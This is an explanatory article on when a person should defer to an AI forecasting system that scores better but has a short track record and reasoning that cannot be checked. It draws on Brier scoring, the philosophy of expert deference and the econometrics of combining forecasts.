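# Deferring to a more accurate forecaster when it is an opaque AI system with a short record

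## The decision, the scores and what an AI forecaster is

A probability forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is to happen by some date. Forecasters often find that a source with a better record than theirs has given a different probability for the same event. To defer is to replace your own probability with the source's, or to give the source's more weight. Deference to human experts is an old subject, but deference to software became a practical one only recently, when language models with search tools began to forecast elections, wars and company filings about as well as skilled people do.

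Suppose your forecast is 30% and an AI forecaster's is 60%. An AI forecaster here is a language model, usually with search tools and added software, that gives probabilities for future events. The question is narrow and has a yes-or-no answer. For example, in spring 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus asked AI systems whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March. You have reason to think the AI is more accurate than you, but you have seen only a few of its past forecasts graded, and you cannot check how it got to 60%. You have to choose one number. It could be 30%, 60% or something in between, or even higher than 60% if each of you has evidence for the event that the other lacks.

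### What each number would score

The Brier score is the usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's score over many questions is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

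| Forecast | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Yours, 30% | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| The AI's, 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The AI's forecast of 60% scores better than your 30% by 0.33 if the event happens, and worse by 0.27 if it does not. Their expected scores are equal when the true chance is 45%. The AI's forecast has the better expected score if the chance is higher than that, and yours does if it is lower.

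More generally, if the true chance is q, a forecast of p scores on average (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The first is the penalty for being off, and it vanishes only when p equals q, so you cannot expect to gain by reporting anything other than what you believe. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted exactly this. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that older grading schemes tempted forecasters to play the system instead of saying what they thought the weather would do. (His formula adds up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions they are twice the modern ones.)

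*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) illustrates what counts as a good score with an index from ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The typical superforecaster, a person selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, scores 68.9, which is closer to the score for constant 50% forecasts than to a perfect score. Someone who assigned 68.9% to the correct outcome on every question would get the same score, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

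Suppose the event in your example does not happen. You score 0.09 and the AI scores 0.36, but this doesn't show that you were right to ignore it, because 60% may have been exactly correct. If it was, the event had a four in ten chance of not happening, and you got the better score with a forecast that was thirty points too low. If the same were true of your forecasts and the AI's on ten separate questions, you would still finish with the better average about one time in six. Competent forecasters usually differ by much less than thirty points, so it takes more questions to tell which of them is more accurate.

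### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability x happen a fraction x of the time. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that forecasts are calibrated only in aggregate. Even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, about 30% of the events given a probability of 0.7 don't happen. Brier's paper has an early example of poor calibration. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only about half the times the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more.

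Calibration is desirable, but it takes little skill. Brier took ten forecasting occasions on which it rained three times. A forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another does best by answering 30% every time. That is the base rate (also called the prior), the probability before anyone's special information is considered. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated on those ten occasions, but is no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella today. On the modern version of the score, the constant 30% forecast gets 0.21, worse than the 0.095 for the actual forecasts Brier was grading, which did separate wet occasions from dry ones. Brier concluded that you also need to know how often a forecaster uses each level of probability, since the most useful forecasts tend to be those near 0 and 1.

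Answering every question with the base rate also works on modern questions. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, March 2026), by engineers at the forecasting company Mantic, describes a set of tournament questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?". In the previous tournament, 18.8% of equivalent questions had resolved yes. Answering 18.8% to every question would have scored 22.3 points on Metaculus's scale, where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Mantic's best single model scored 45.8. Someone who knew the base rate but had read none of the questions could therefore have scored nearly half as many points as the model.

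You and the AI can both be calibrated and still disagree. Events you put at 30% may happen 30% of the time, and events the AI puts at 60% may happen 60% of the time, but you can't infer from this how often events happen when you put them at 30% and the AI puts them at 60%. For that you need to know who has the better information and how much of it you both have.

### Log odds

Forecasters who combine probabilities often convert them to log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because percentages are a clumsy scale for evidence. A probability of 50% becomes 0, your 30% becomes −0.85, and the AI's 60% becomes +0.41. The two forecasts differ by about 1.25, which means the AI's odds (3 to 2 in favour) are three and a half times yours (3 to 7).

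This scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. Suppose you read a news report that is twice as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it is not. The report adds ln 2, or 0.69, to your log odds, which moves you from −0.85 to −0.15, or 46%. It would add 0.69 to anyone's log odds, but the change in percentage points would depend on where they started.

Log odds also reflect differences near 0 and 1 that barely affect the Brier score. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, compares a 3% forecast with a 0.3% forecast. The odds differ tenfold, but if the event does not happen, the Brier scores differ by less than 0.001.

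### From a question to a number

The simplest AI forecaster is a language model that receives a question in a single prompt and returns a percentage. Stronger systems surround the model with a scaffold, software that runs its searches, repeats its forecasts and combines them. Alur, Stadie and colleagues built one such system at a laboratory of the hedge fund Bridgewater and describe it in unusual detail in *AIA Forecaster* (2025).

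Ten copies of a forecasting agent work independently on the same question. Each one chooses its own search terms, reads the results, and uses them to decide what to search for next, then writes out its reasoning and a probability. The system needs search because a language model's own knowledge stops at some date before its release. On 64 live prediction-market questions, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Answering 50% to every question would have scored much better than 0.361.

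The ten answers differ because one run may miss a key article, another may use the wrong base rate, and the model's output is partly random. Alur and colleagues compared ways of combining the answers in a backtest, which uses questions whose answers are already known (so the AI may have seen them). A single run scored 0.1182 and the plain average of ten scored 0.1140. Having a language model read the ten forecasts and produce a new one did worse than averaging, because the model gave outliers too much weight. Adding a supervisor agent, which finds the points on which the ten runs disagree and searches for more information to resolve them, improved the score to 0.1125. The agent's revised forecast replaces the average only when the agent reports high confidence in the revision.

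The last step is recalibration. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% where 85% would be right. The system corrects for this with Platt scaling, which here means multiplying the log odds by the square root of 3, or about 1.73. The score fell again, to 0.1076. If the AI in your example uses the same recalibration, its 60% forecast was roughly 56% before this step.

Other builders use variations on this method. Mantic first has research agents write a briefing. A prediction model then draws up several scenarios for *when* the event might next occur, weights them, and calculates the probability that it comes before the deadline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi AI, whose system led the ForecastBench tournament table in July 2026, splits the question into sub-questions,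 filters the search results for relevance and recency, and has several models forecast before another one weighs up their reasoning. Some builders also keep their forecasts between a set minimum and maximum. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses, suggests they do this because a near-certain forecast based on one hallucination or stale news story can wipe out a season of gains. It also reports that winning bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with about 7 for the others.

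### The human yardsticks

A Brier score of 0.10 is excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones, so testers compare AI forecasters with people or markets on the same questions when possible. Four such comparisons are common.

- The crowd is a combined forecast from everyone who answered a question, such as Metaculus's Community Prediction.
- Superforecasters got their name from tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, whose organisers put the top 2% of the first year into elite teams, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* recounts; Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row.
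- Metaculus Pro forecasters are people whom Metaculus picks for records built up over several years, with at least 176 resolved questions each and a median above 900.
- A market price comes from contracts that pay out a fixed sum if the event happens, so that 60 cents for a contract paying a dollar reads as roughly 60%.

In November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* in December that a team of ten Pros had finished ahead of the ten best bots, but by a margin too small to distinguish from luck.

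### A short record and reasoning you cannot check

Those Pros each have hundreds of graded forecasts, and the AI in your example does not. A forecast can be graded only when its question resolves. FutureSearch says that if a builder changes a bot's prompt today, it takes a few months to learn from a live tournament whether the change helped, and the evidence is only a few hundred noisy questions. By then the builder may well have switched to a newer language model, so part of the record comes from a system you can no longer consult. FutureSearch reckons that with a few dozen live questions, almost any two competent systems are statistically tied.

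How easily you can check an AI's reasoning doesn't depend on how long its record is. A hobbyist's bot with public code may have twenty graded forecasts, and a company's closed system may have thousands. Grading more forecasts doesn't make the reasoning easier to follow, although with a long enough record you might stop minding. Opaque reasoning is a bigger problem when the record is short, because that is when you would most want to examine the argument.

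"Opaque" can mean two things. One is that the developer has not disclosed the system's design. FutureSearch does not disclose the internals of its production system, and Torchcast, another company near the top of ForecastBench's early rankings, told the Forecasting Research Institute little more than that it uses a proprietary arrangement of several agents. You then do not know whether the 60% already includes a market price, or whether software moved it further from 50% as a final step. The developer could answer both questions by publishing the design.

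Publication would not help if the reasons given with a forecast did not produce it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and returned 7%, with 212 sources and four reasons, including the number of viruses that cause colds and people's low interest in daily nasal sprays. These reasons are sensible, but they would also have fit an answer of 3% or 15%.

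Harford remarks that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent written trace does not guarantee faithful reasoning, because an agent can reach a conclusion that its earlier steps do not support. This is especially hard to catch in forecasting, where nobody yet knows the right answer. A scaffold can further separate the forecast from the written reasoning. When the final figure is an average of ten runs, multiplied by 1.73 in log odds, no single chain of argument led to it. Some designers are trying to tie the forecast more closely to the stated reasoning. In *LEAP* (2026), the language model judges only what each piece of evidence implies, and an explicit probability calculation turns those judgments into the forecast. A reader can then see how much each item contributed, although the judgments themselves still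 come from the model.

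## What it means to defer to a better forecaster

Philosophers have studied how to respond to a forecast like the AI's 60% when it comes from a human adviser or another source a person might defer to, such as their own better-informed future self. The simplest rule they have proposed is to adopt the forecaster's number.

### Adopting the number

They call this rule Reflection. Let P stand for your probabilities before you see the AI's forecast. You reflect the AI on a question if, for every number x it might give,

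P(event | the AI's probability is x) = x

where the bar means "given that". In the example x is 60%, so your 30% becomes 60%. If the AI had given 5%, you would have gone to 5% just as readily.

Deferring to the AI assumes more than that it is calibrated. Your probabilities already take into account everything you know, so if you defer, you think that events happen 60% of the time when the AI's estimate is 60% and yours is 30%, which means your estimate adds no information once you have the AI's.

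Reflection also requires your probability before you see the AI's forecast to equal the average of the forecasts it might give, weighted by how likely you think each one is. For example, you could be at 30% because you think there is a one-in-four chance that the AI will give 60% and a three-in-four chance that it will give 20%. If you were sure it would give 60%, your own probability should already be 60%.

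No real forecaster is calibrated well enough for Reflection to be exactly right. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, defends Reflection as a useful idealisation for people such as policymakers who take advice from scientists. Such people know the expert's probabilities are somewhat off but not in which direction, and they can still expect to do better with the expert's probabilities than with their own.

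### Experts and gurus

When you copy a forecaster you rely on her information, and also on her judgment, meaning the way she draws conclusions from it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses "expert" for someone you defer to on both counts, and for an expert Reflection is the right rule. But suppose a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, and you have been secretly seeding the clouds. Her judgment may be perfect, but it would be silly to copy her 5%. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser you treat this way a guru:

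P(event | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(event | X)

where X is whatever you know and the adviser doesn't.

Suppose the question is again whether OpenAI will file before 15 March, and at a small dinner last night you heard its finance chief complain that the accounts were nowhere near ready. The AI can't have read about this. If you think you were three times as likely to hear such a complaint from a company that will miss the date as from one that will meet it, the AI's odds of 3 to 2 fall to 1 to 2, and your forecast should be 33%. That is close to your original forecast, but you reached it by updating the AI's. You may be able to skip the arithmetic by adding the remark to the question and running the AI again.

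The AI may qualify as an expert if your 30% came from news articles and a base rate, since it has probably found the same articles and more. If you know something that isn't online, it may instead qualify as a guru. The correction is right only if the AI lacks your evidence. If newspapers had reported the delay, the AI's 60% would probably account for it already, and you would be counting it twice.

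Elga thinks it is rarely reasonable to defer completely in either way. He would believe his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. He adds that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you could be wrong about which advisers are good. The risk of misjudging the adviser is the more pressing worry when the adviser is an AI with a short record.

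### Experts who doubt themselves

Reflection also has a logical problem. Suppose you want to defer to whichever of two AI systems is the better forecaster, but you don't know which one that is. System A assigns a 70% probability to being the better one. If you suppose that A is better, you are certain of it under that supposition, but adopting all of A's opinions would make you only 70% sure of it, which is a contradiction.

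*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert modest if it is not certain that it is the one to defer to. The contradiction arises for every modest expert, and most sensible experts are modest. The usual fix, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert. This resembles deferring to Elga's guru, where the information the guru lacks is that it is the expert.

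Dorst and colleagues show that this repair, New Reflection, is too weak. Imagine an expert who gives only 20% to whichever of two possibilities is true. You give each possibility 50%, so you are always closer to the truth, and anyone who bets on the expert's favourite always loses. You can still satisfy New Reflection, because it depends only on the opinions the expert would hold after learning that it was the expert, however bad its actual opinions are. In this example, learning that would also tell the expert which possibility was true.

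### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start from decisions instead. On their account, you defer to someone if you would rather let them choose for you, using their probabilities and your goals, than choose for yourself. They compare this to granting a power of attorney. They then work out how your probabilities must relate to the expert's for this to be so, and call the condition total trust. For a yes-or-no event it comes to this, for every threshold t:

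P(event | the expert's probability is at least t) ≥ t

P(event | the expert's probability is at most t) ≤ t

If you learn that the expert gives a claim a probability of 60% or higher, your own probability becomes 60% or higher. The full version of this test covers the expert's estimate of any quantity, such as the inches of rain next week. A modest expert, one that is unsure of its own judgment, can pass. For example, if you are at 50-50 between two possibilities, and the expert gives at least 80% to whichever one is true, you should let it decide, however much it doubts itself.

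The paper proves that total trust is equivalent to preferring the expert's decisions to your own, whatever the decision. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if you expect to score best by reporting what you believe, as with the Brier score.

A better Brier score alone is not enough to justify deferring to a forecaster. In an example equivalent to one in the paper, you give an event a 40% chance. Half the time the forecaster says 90%, and the event then happens 80% of the time. The other half of the time she says 40%, and it never happens. Her average Brier score is 0.165, and yours is 0.24. Someone offers you a ticket for 85 cents that pays a dollar if the event happens. If she decides for you, she buys whenever she says 90%, and you lose an average of five cents per ticket. On your own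 forecast, you would never have bought one. AI forecasters' records usually consist of average scores, which can hide this sort of overconfidence.

### Better than you, and still worth correcting

You can trust a forecaster totally without copying her. *Local Trust*, a post in the series *Deference and Delegation*, has an example with a weather forecaster called Alice. You put the chance of rain at 40% before you hear from her, and you know this about her forecasts:

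| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day in 15 | Always |
| 75% | 1 day in 3 | 70% of the time |
| 25% | 2 days in 5 | 25% of the time |
| 0% | 1 day in 5 | Never |

If you learn only that her probability of rain is 75% or higher, you move to 75%, because the days when she is certain make up for her overconfidence on the others. The same holds for the other thresholds, so you trust her totally about rain. But if you learn that her probability is exactly 75%, you should move to 70%.

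Suppose a ticket costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. If you relied on your earlier opinion that the chance of rain is 40%, you would never buy it and would make nothing. If Alice decided for you, she would buy on the six days in fifteen when her forecast is 75% or 100%, and you would make 1.2 cents a day on average. If you heard her forecast first and corrected it, you would buy only when she said 100%, and you would make about 1.9 cents a day.

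So you would rather let her decide than act on your earlier opinion, and you would do better still by combining her forecast with what you know. *Local Trust* gives the more familiar case of a doctor who puts a treatment's chance of working at 70%. The doctor's opinion is better than your earlier one, but you may be able to improve on it with something you know about your medical history.

The correction can also move your forecast past the other forecaster's number. In a reply to a reader, the post's author gives an example in which you are at 50%, and Alice says 60% whenever it will rain and 40% whenever it won't. If she says 60%, you should be certain of rain.

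The same thing can happen with your 30% and the AI's 60%. Suppose that before looking you saw six chances in ten that it would give 10%, three in ten that it would give 60%, and one in ten that it would give 90%. You would adopt its 10% or its 90%, but you think that only half the events it puts at 60% happen. These figures are consistent with your 30%, and they satisfy total trust on this question. When the AI gives 60%, you should move to 50%.

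How well a correction like this works depends on how well you know the AI's errors. If you have seen the outcomes of only a few of its forecasts, you would be guessing whether to treat its 60% as 50% or 70%. Roussos's defence of copying the number is strongest in this situation.

A related dispute is whether an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons or be one reason among them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers this question for AI systems. The argument for replacement is that if a system is right more often than you are, any compromise between its view and yours will make you less accurate. Alice is a counterexample, since 70% is a compromise between her 75% and your 40% and is more accurate than either. Lange instead objects that the system may never have considered one of your reasons. If its reasoning is opaque and its record is good, you may wrongly assume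 that it did.

Lange therefore wants the AI's output to count as one reason among others, but under the resulting rule you mostly defer. The exceptions are when the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself, you see signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or you have evidence the system has plausibly missed, as in the cloud-seeding case.

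### Deference limited to a subject

You would use the US National Weather Service's forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella, but you would ignore its prediction of Nvidia's share price in ten years. Most real deference is limited to certain subjects in this way. Dorst and colleagues account for this by applying total trust only to quantities that depend on the answer to a particular question. The link between total trust and accuracy still holds. You trust a forecaster totally about next week's rain exactly when you expect her estimate of it to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure. They proved only half of the corresponding link with decisions and conjectured the rest.

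If you have total trust in an expert on every question, and the expert has no doubts about itself, you must also satisfy Reflection toward it. This does not follow if you trust the expert only on some questions, which is why you can correct Alice's 75% even if she has no doubts about herself.

It is hard to say where a subject ends. Elga credits Rich Thomason with the point that any sort of evidence might bear on the weather, so trusting a forecaster about rain may mean trusting her to assess almost anything. The OpenAI question might depend on securities rules, the state of the market, a lawsuit or one executive's change of mind. An AI with an excellent record on company filings could still be poor at judging whichever of these decides the answer.

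Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* uses "local" in another sense, to mean deferring to an expert on one proposition at a time instead of adopting its whole set of probabilities. Anyone who would adopt the whole set should also adopt a single probability learned on its own, and Gallow proves that the reverse fails only for one peculiar family of experts. You can therefore apply Reflection to the AI's 60% without knowing its other probabilities.

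### Whether a surprising answer counts against the source

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends a principle called Independence. According to this principle, when you judge how far to trust someone's belief about a claim in order to decide whether to change your own, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own belief about that claim. Independence therefore rules out treating the gap between the AI's 60% and your 30% as a sign that the AI has made a mistake. Without it, you could dismiss anyone who disagreed with you by arguing that the event is unlikely, that the other forecaster thinks it likely, and that she must therefore be wrong.

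Elga supports a similar view by considering a long run of disagreements. Suppose you and a friend judge many horse races, and whenever you disagree, you are 70% sure that you are right. You would end up almost certain that you were the better judge, even if nobody ever told you who won. This mistake would be easy to make with a new AI system, because you might read hundreds of its forecasts before many of the questions resolve.

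The philosopher Thomas Kelly objected that rules like this ignore evidence. Suppose two equally good forecasters see the same evidence, which supports 20%, but one says 20% and the other says 80%. If they give each other equal weight, both end at 50%, whatever the evidence supports. Christensen replies that Independence covers only how to respond to the disagreement, and that the forecaster at 80% has another reason to move because he misread the evidence. That is a fair defence of the principle, but it won't help you decide, because you can't tell from your own reasoning whether you are the one who misread the evidence.

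If you set aside your own reasoning about a question, you may have little left with which to judge an AI that has a short record. Christensen considers two rules. The first requires you to move towards the other view unless you have independent reason to think that you are more reliable. You would then have to move towards the views of a conspiracy theorist who rejects everything you believe, because you would have no undisputed ground on which to answer him. Christensen prefers the second rule, which requires you to move only as far as you have good independent reason to think well of the other party, and further if you have strong reason to think them your superior. An AI that has done well on ten questions may look as good as one that has done equally well on a thousand, but you have weaker grounds for thinking it is good, and so less reason to move towards its forecast.

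The case for counting a surprising answer comes from Bayes' rule, which covers learning of any kind:

P(event | report) = P(report | event) × P(event) / P(report)

Roussos gives the example of a weather app that shows a 30% chance of a hurricane hitting London. On the Bayesian view, your response depends on how likely the app was to show 30% if a hurricane was coming, and how likely it was to show 30% if one wasn't. Both likelihoods depend on the chance that the app is broken. Some forecasts are much more likely to come from a broken app than from a working one, and you ignore part of your evidence if you refuse to consider this.

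Roussos doubts that people can follow this advice. Hardly anyone has a view on how likely an app is to report exactly 30%, and someone who knows nothing about hurricanes has little basis for correcting the forecast with their own guess. He thinks you should adopt the expert's number unless the report itself makes you suspicious of the expert.

Defenders of Independence agree that some answers should make you suspicious. Suppose you and a friend work out your shares of the bill for a modest dinner, and you get $28 while she gets $280. Elga suggests asking who you would have said, before doing the sum, was more likely to be right if you disagreed and you found her answer absurd. You would probably have said that you were, and that judgment doesn't rely on the sum.

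Christensen considers a harder case. You calculate that your share of the bill is $43 and check it repeatedly with a calculator, but your friend, who seems to have checked just as carefully, announces $45. Two people who are that careful almost never disagree, so one of you may be joking, drunk or only pretending to check. You can rule out more of these explanations for yourself than for her, which gives you reason to trust your answer more than hers. You could have made this argument before seeing the bill, so it doesn't depend on your answer being $43.

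Weatherson, in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, warns that exceptions to a rule about disagreement have to stay narrow. Such a rule is useful only when someone rejects reasoning that you accept, and if you could disqualify them for rejecting it, the rule would never apply. He also argues that giving equal weight to equally able people is a self-defeating policy. Able philosophers reject it, so by its own standard you should be only about half confident in it. If the policy implies a probability of 50% for some claim and a rival view implies 70%, you should apparently settle on 60%, not the 50% that the policy recommends.

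Repeated disagreement can give you reason to distrust a source without violating Independence. Christensen imagines that everyone owns a different almanac. Ninety-nine in a hundred are 98% accurate, and the rest, from a terrible publisher, are 1% accurate. You have excellent reason to think that yours is good. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one yes-or-no fact, your confidence in your own entry should fall from 98% to about 60%. If it also contradicts yours on a second, unrelated fact, the chance that the stranger's almanac is bad is about 86% (assuming that good almanacs make their mistakes independently), and after seventeen contradictions in a row you can have no real doubt that it is bad.

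If you and another forecaster repeatedly disagree by a wide margin, you can conclude that the other forecaster is unreliable without knowing anything about the facts in dispute, but only if you have independent grounds for trusting your own forecasts more. If the AI has beaten people like you in tournaments, a long run of large disagreements may mean that your forecasts are the unreliable ones.

### An AI at 60% and an AI at 99%

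To compare the two views, suppose you think nine in ten of the AI's runs are sound and the rest are broken, perhaps because the system misread the question or relied on an outdated news story. You would adopt the number from a sound run, but ignore a broken one and stay at 30%.

If you follow Independence, you ask how often sound and broken runs produce each figure on questions in general. Suppose both kinds give about 60% on one question in ten and about 99% on one in ten. Then neither figure is evidence about whether this run is sound. If you also count your own view of the question, you might think a sound run would give 60% one time in ten here, but 99% only one time in a hundred. A figure of 99% would then make it slightly more likely than not that the run is broken.

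| Your final forecast | The AI gives 60% | The AI gives 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Setting your own reasoning aside | 57% | 92% |
| Counting how surprising the answer is | 57% | 63% |

The two views agree about the 60%. A thirty-point gap is large, but a sound system could easily produce it, so you have no good reason to trust the AI less.

The two views disagree about the 99% forecast only because of the "one time in a hundred", so it matters where you got that figure. If it came from your own arguments that OpenAI won't file in time, Independence forbids you to use it. It is also probably too low. At 30% you already accept that the company may well file, and a source that always found decisive evidence would give a near-certain yes on about three in ten of the questions you put at 30%, so a 99% forecast is nothing like a forecast of eggplants. If the figure came from graded cases in which you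 were near 30% and the AI was near 99%, you could use it on either view, but a short record will contain few or no such cases.

A near-certain forecast is easier to check than a middling one, because it is justified only if the run found a fact that nearly settles the question. If OpenAI has already filed publicly, you can find the document in a minute and raise your own forecast from 30% to 99%. If the document isn't where it should be, you have a reason to doubt the run, independent of your original 30%.

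## How much weight your own forecast keeps

If neither forecast looks faulty, you can take a weighted average of the two. If your 30% gets a weight of w and the AI's 60% gets a weight of 1 − w, your final forecast is (60 − 30w)%. Equal weights give 45%, and w = 0 means copying the AI. The best weight depends on how accurate each of you is and how often you make the same mistakes.

### The weights with the smallest error

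The economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights in 1969. They assumed that both forecasters are unbiased, meaning that each one's errors average out to zero. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, so if you say 30% and the event happens, your error is −0.7. You need three numbers:

- s1, the typical size of your errors (the square root of your Brier score)
- s2, the same for the AI
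- r, the error correlation, which measures how far the two of you tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, from 0 if your errors are unrelated to 1 if they always move together

The mixture's error is w times yours plus 1 − w times the AI's. Its average square, which is the mixture's expected Brier score, comes to

w²s1² + (1 − w)²s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

To find the lowest point, set the slope with respect to w to zero and solve for w:

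your weight = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

Suppose s1 is 0.40 and s2 is 0.35, so that your Brier score is 0.16 and the AI's is 0.1225.

| Error correlation | Your weight | Final forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 47% | 0.069 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 49% | 0.103 |
| 0.8 | 18% | 55% | 0.121 |
| 0.875 | 0% | 60% | 0.1225 |
| 0.9 | −11% | 63% | 0.122 |

The AI is equally accurate in every row, but your weight falls from 43% to below zero as your errors and the AI's become more correlated. Mixing the two forecasts also helps less. The mixture scores much better than the AI alone at a correlation of 0.5, but only about 0.002 better at 0.8.

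Your weight reaches zero when r equals s2/s1, which is 0.875 here. At that point your error amounts to the AI's error plus unrelated noise of your own, so your forecast adds nothing to the AI's. Reflection, the rule of adopting the expert's number outright, assumes this situation.

A negative weight on your own forecast can make sense. Suppose you and the AI both read the same exaggerated news coverage, and it sways you more than the AI. When your forecast is above the AI's, the coverage has probably pushed the AI's too high as well, so the AI's forecast should come down. In the example, your forecast is below the AI's, so the AI's 60% goes up to 63%. You would need a long shared record to be confident of a correlation as precise as 0.9, and without one it is safer to treat a negative weight as zero.

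You can also write the formula in terms of how much you and the AI disagree. Let D be the average squared gap between your forecasts and the AI's on the same questions. The outcome cancels when you subtract one error from the other, so D is the same as the bottom half of the formula, and a little algebra gives

your weight = 1/2 − (your Brier score − the AI's Brier score) / 2D

You can measure D before questions resolve. In the example, you and the AI typically differ by 38 points at a correlation of 0.5, 24 points at 0.8 and 17 points at 0.9. The same lead in accuracy counts for more when the gaps are small, because an AI that seldom differs much from you can build up that lead only by being closer to the outcome most of the times it does.

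### Why errors on yes-or-no questions are so alike

A correlation of 0.8 between two forecasters' errors doesn't necessarily mean that they think alike, because everyone's error on a question includes the same luck. If the true chance of an event is 60% and it doesn't happen, everyone who gave a sensible forecast was too high. Two people who had never read the same article could therefore have errors with a correlation close to 0.8.

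Suppose luck accounts for 0.10 of each Brier score in the example. Avoidable mistakes then account for 0.06 of your 0.16 and 0.0225 of the AI's 0.1225. Even if your mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the shared luck produces an error correlation of 0.10/(0.40 × 0.35), or 0.71. The correlation could be 0.5 only if luck accounted for 0.07 or less of each score, or if your mistakes tended to offset the AI's.

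Luck doesn't affect the weights, however, because it cancels in both the top and bottom of the formula. With unrelated mistakes, your weight is the AI's avoidable error divided by the total avoidable error, 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.06), or 27%. A high correlation alone is therefore no reason to give up your own forecast, because its effect depends on how it compares with s2/s1. All three numbers should come from the same questions, since a correlation from coin-flip questions would be misleading if combined with Brier scores from easy ones.

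### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

Economists have combined forecasts with formulas like this one for half a century, and the plain average keeps doing as well or better. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. It is a puzzle because equal weights are one of the formula's possible results, so the best weights can never do worse.

Nobody knows the best weights, so people have to estimate them from past errors. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis showed that when the best weights are close to equal, estimating them can make the combined forecast less accurate than weighting the forecasts equally, as summarised in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017). The usual derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers, but Claeskens and co-authors accounted for the fact that estimated weights are random, since they depend on how a limited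 set of past questions happened to turn out. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, this randomness means that a mixture of two unbiased forecasts can be biased and can vary more than a plain average does.

In the example with a correlation of 0.8, your weight should be 18%, but twenty questions are too few to estimate it reliably. Suppose you know that you and the AI typically differ by 24 points, but you have to estimate its lead in Brier score from questions you both answered. The true lead is 0.0375. The difference between your scores on a single question typically varies by about 0.17, so the lead you measure over twenty questions will typically be off by 0.038, about as much as the lead itself. If you measured no lead, you would give yourself a weight of 50%, and if you measured twice the true lead, your weight would be −14%.

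| What you do | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Keep your own forecast | 0.160 |
| Split equally | 0.127 |
| Estimate the weights from 20 shared questions | 0.127 |
| Copy the AI | 0.123 |
| Estimate the weights from 100 shared questions | 0.122 |
| Use the true best weights | 0.121 |

If you and the AI have both forecast fewer than about twenty of the same questions, you would do better to weight the two forecasts equally than to estimate the weights. You would need about 65 such questions before estimated weights beat copying the AI. Shrinkage, which pulls the AI's measured lead in accuracy towards what you expected beforehand, would make the estimates less erratic.

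The last five rows are also close together. Smith and Wallis thought the gain at stake in the puzzle had "no practical significance". *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) supports them by proving that standard statistical tests generally can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because ordinary variation in the forecasts being combined obscures the effect of changing the weights.

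An equal split can still do much worse than copying the AI. If your Brier score were 0.20, the AI's were 0.08 and the correlation were 0.6, an equal split would score 0.108. The economists' result applies to forecasters of roughly similar skill. With a short record, you often can't tell whether you and the AI are similarly skilled, so the choice between splitting and copying depends on what else you know about the AI.

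More data also helps only if the forecasters stay the same. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists changing conditions as another likely reason why estimated weights perform unreliably. For example, if an AI's builder has just switched to a new language model, the AI's errors may now be smaller or less like yours, and your old estimates would not reflect that.

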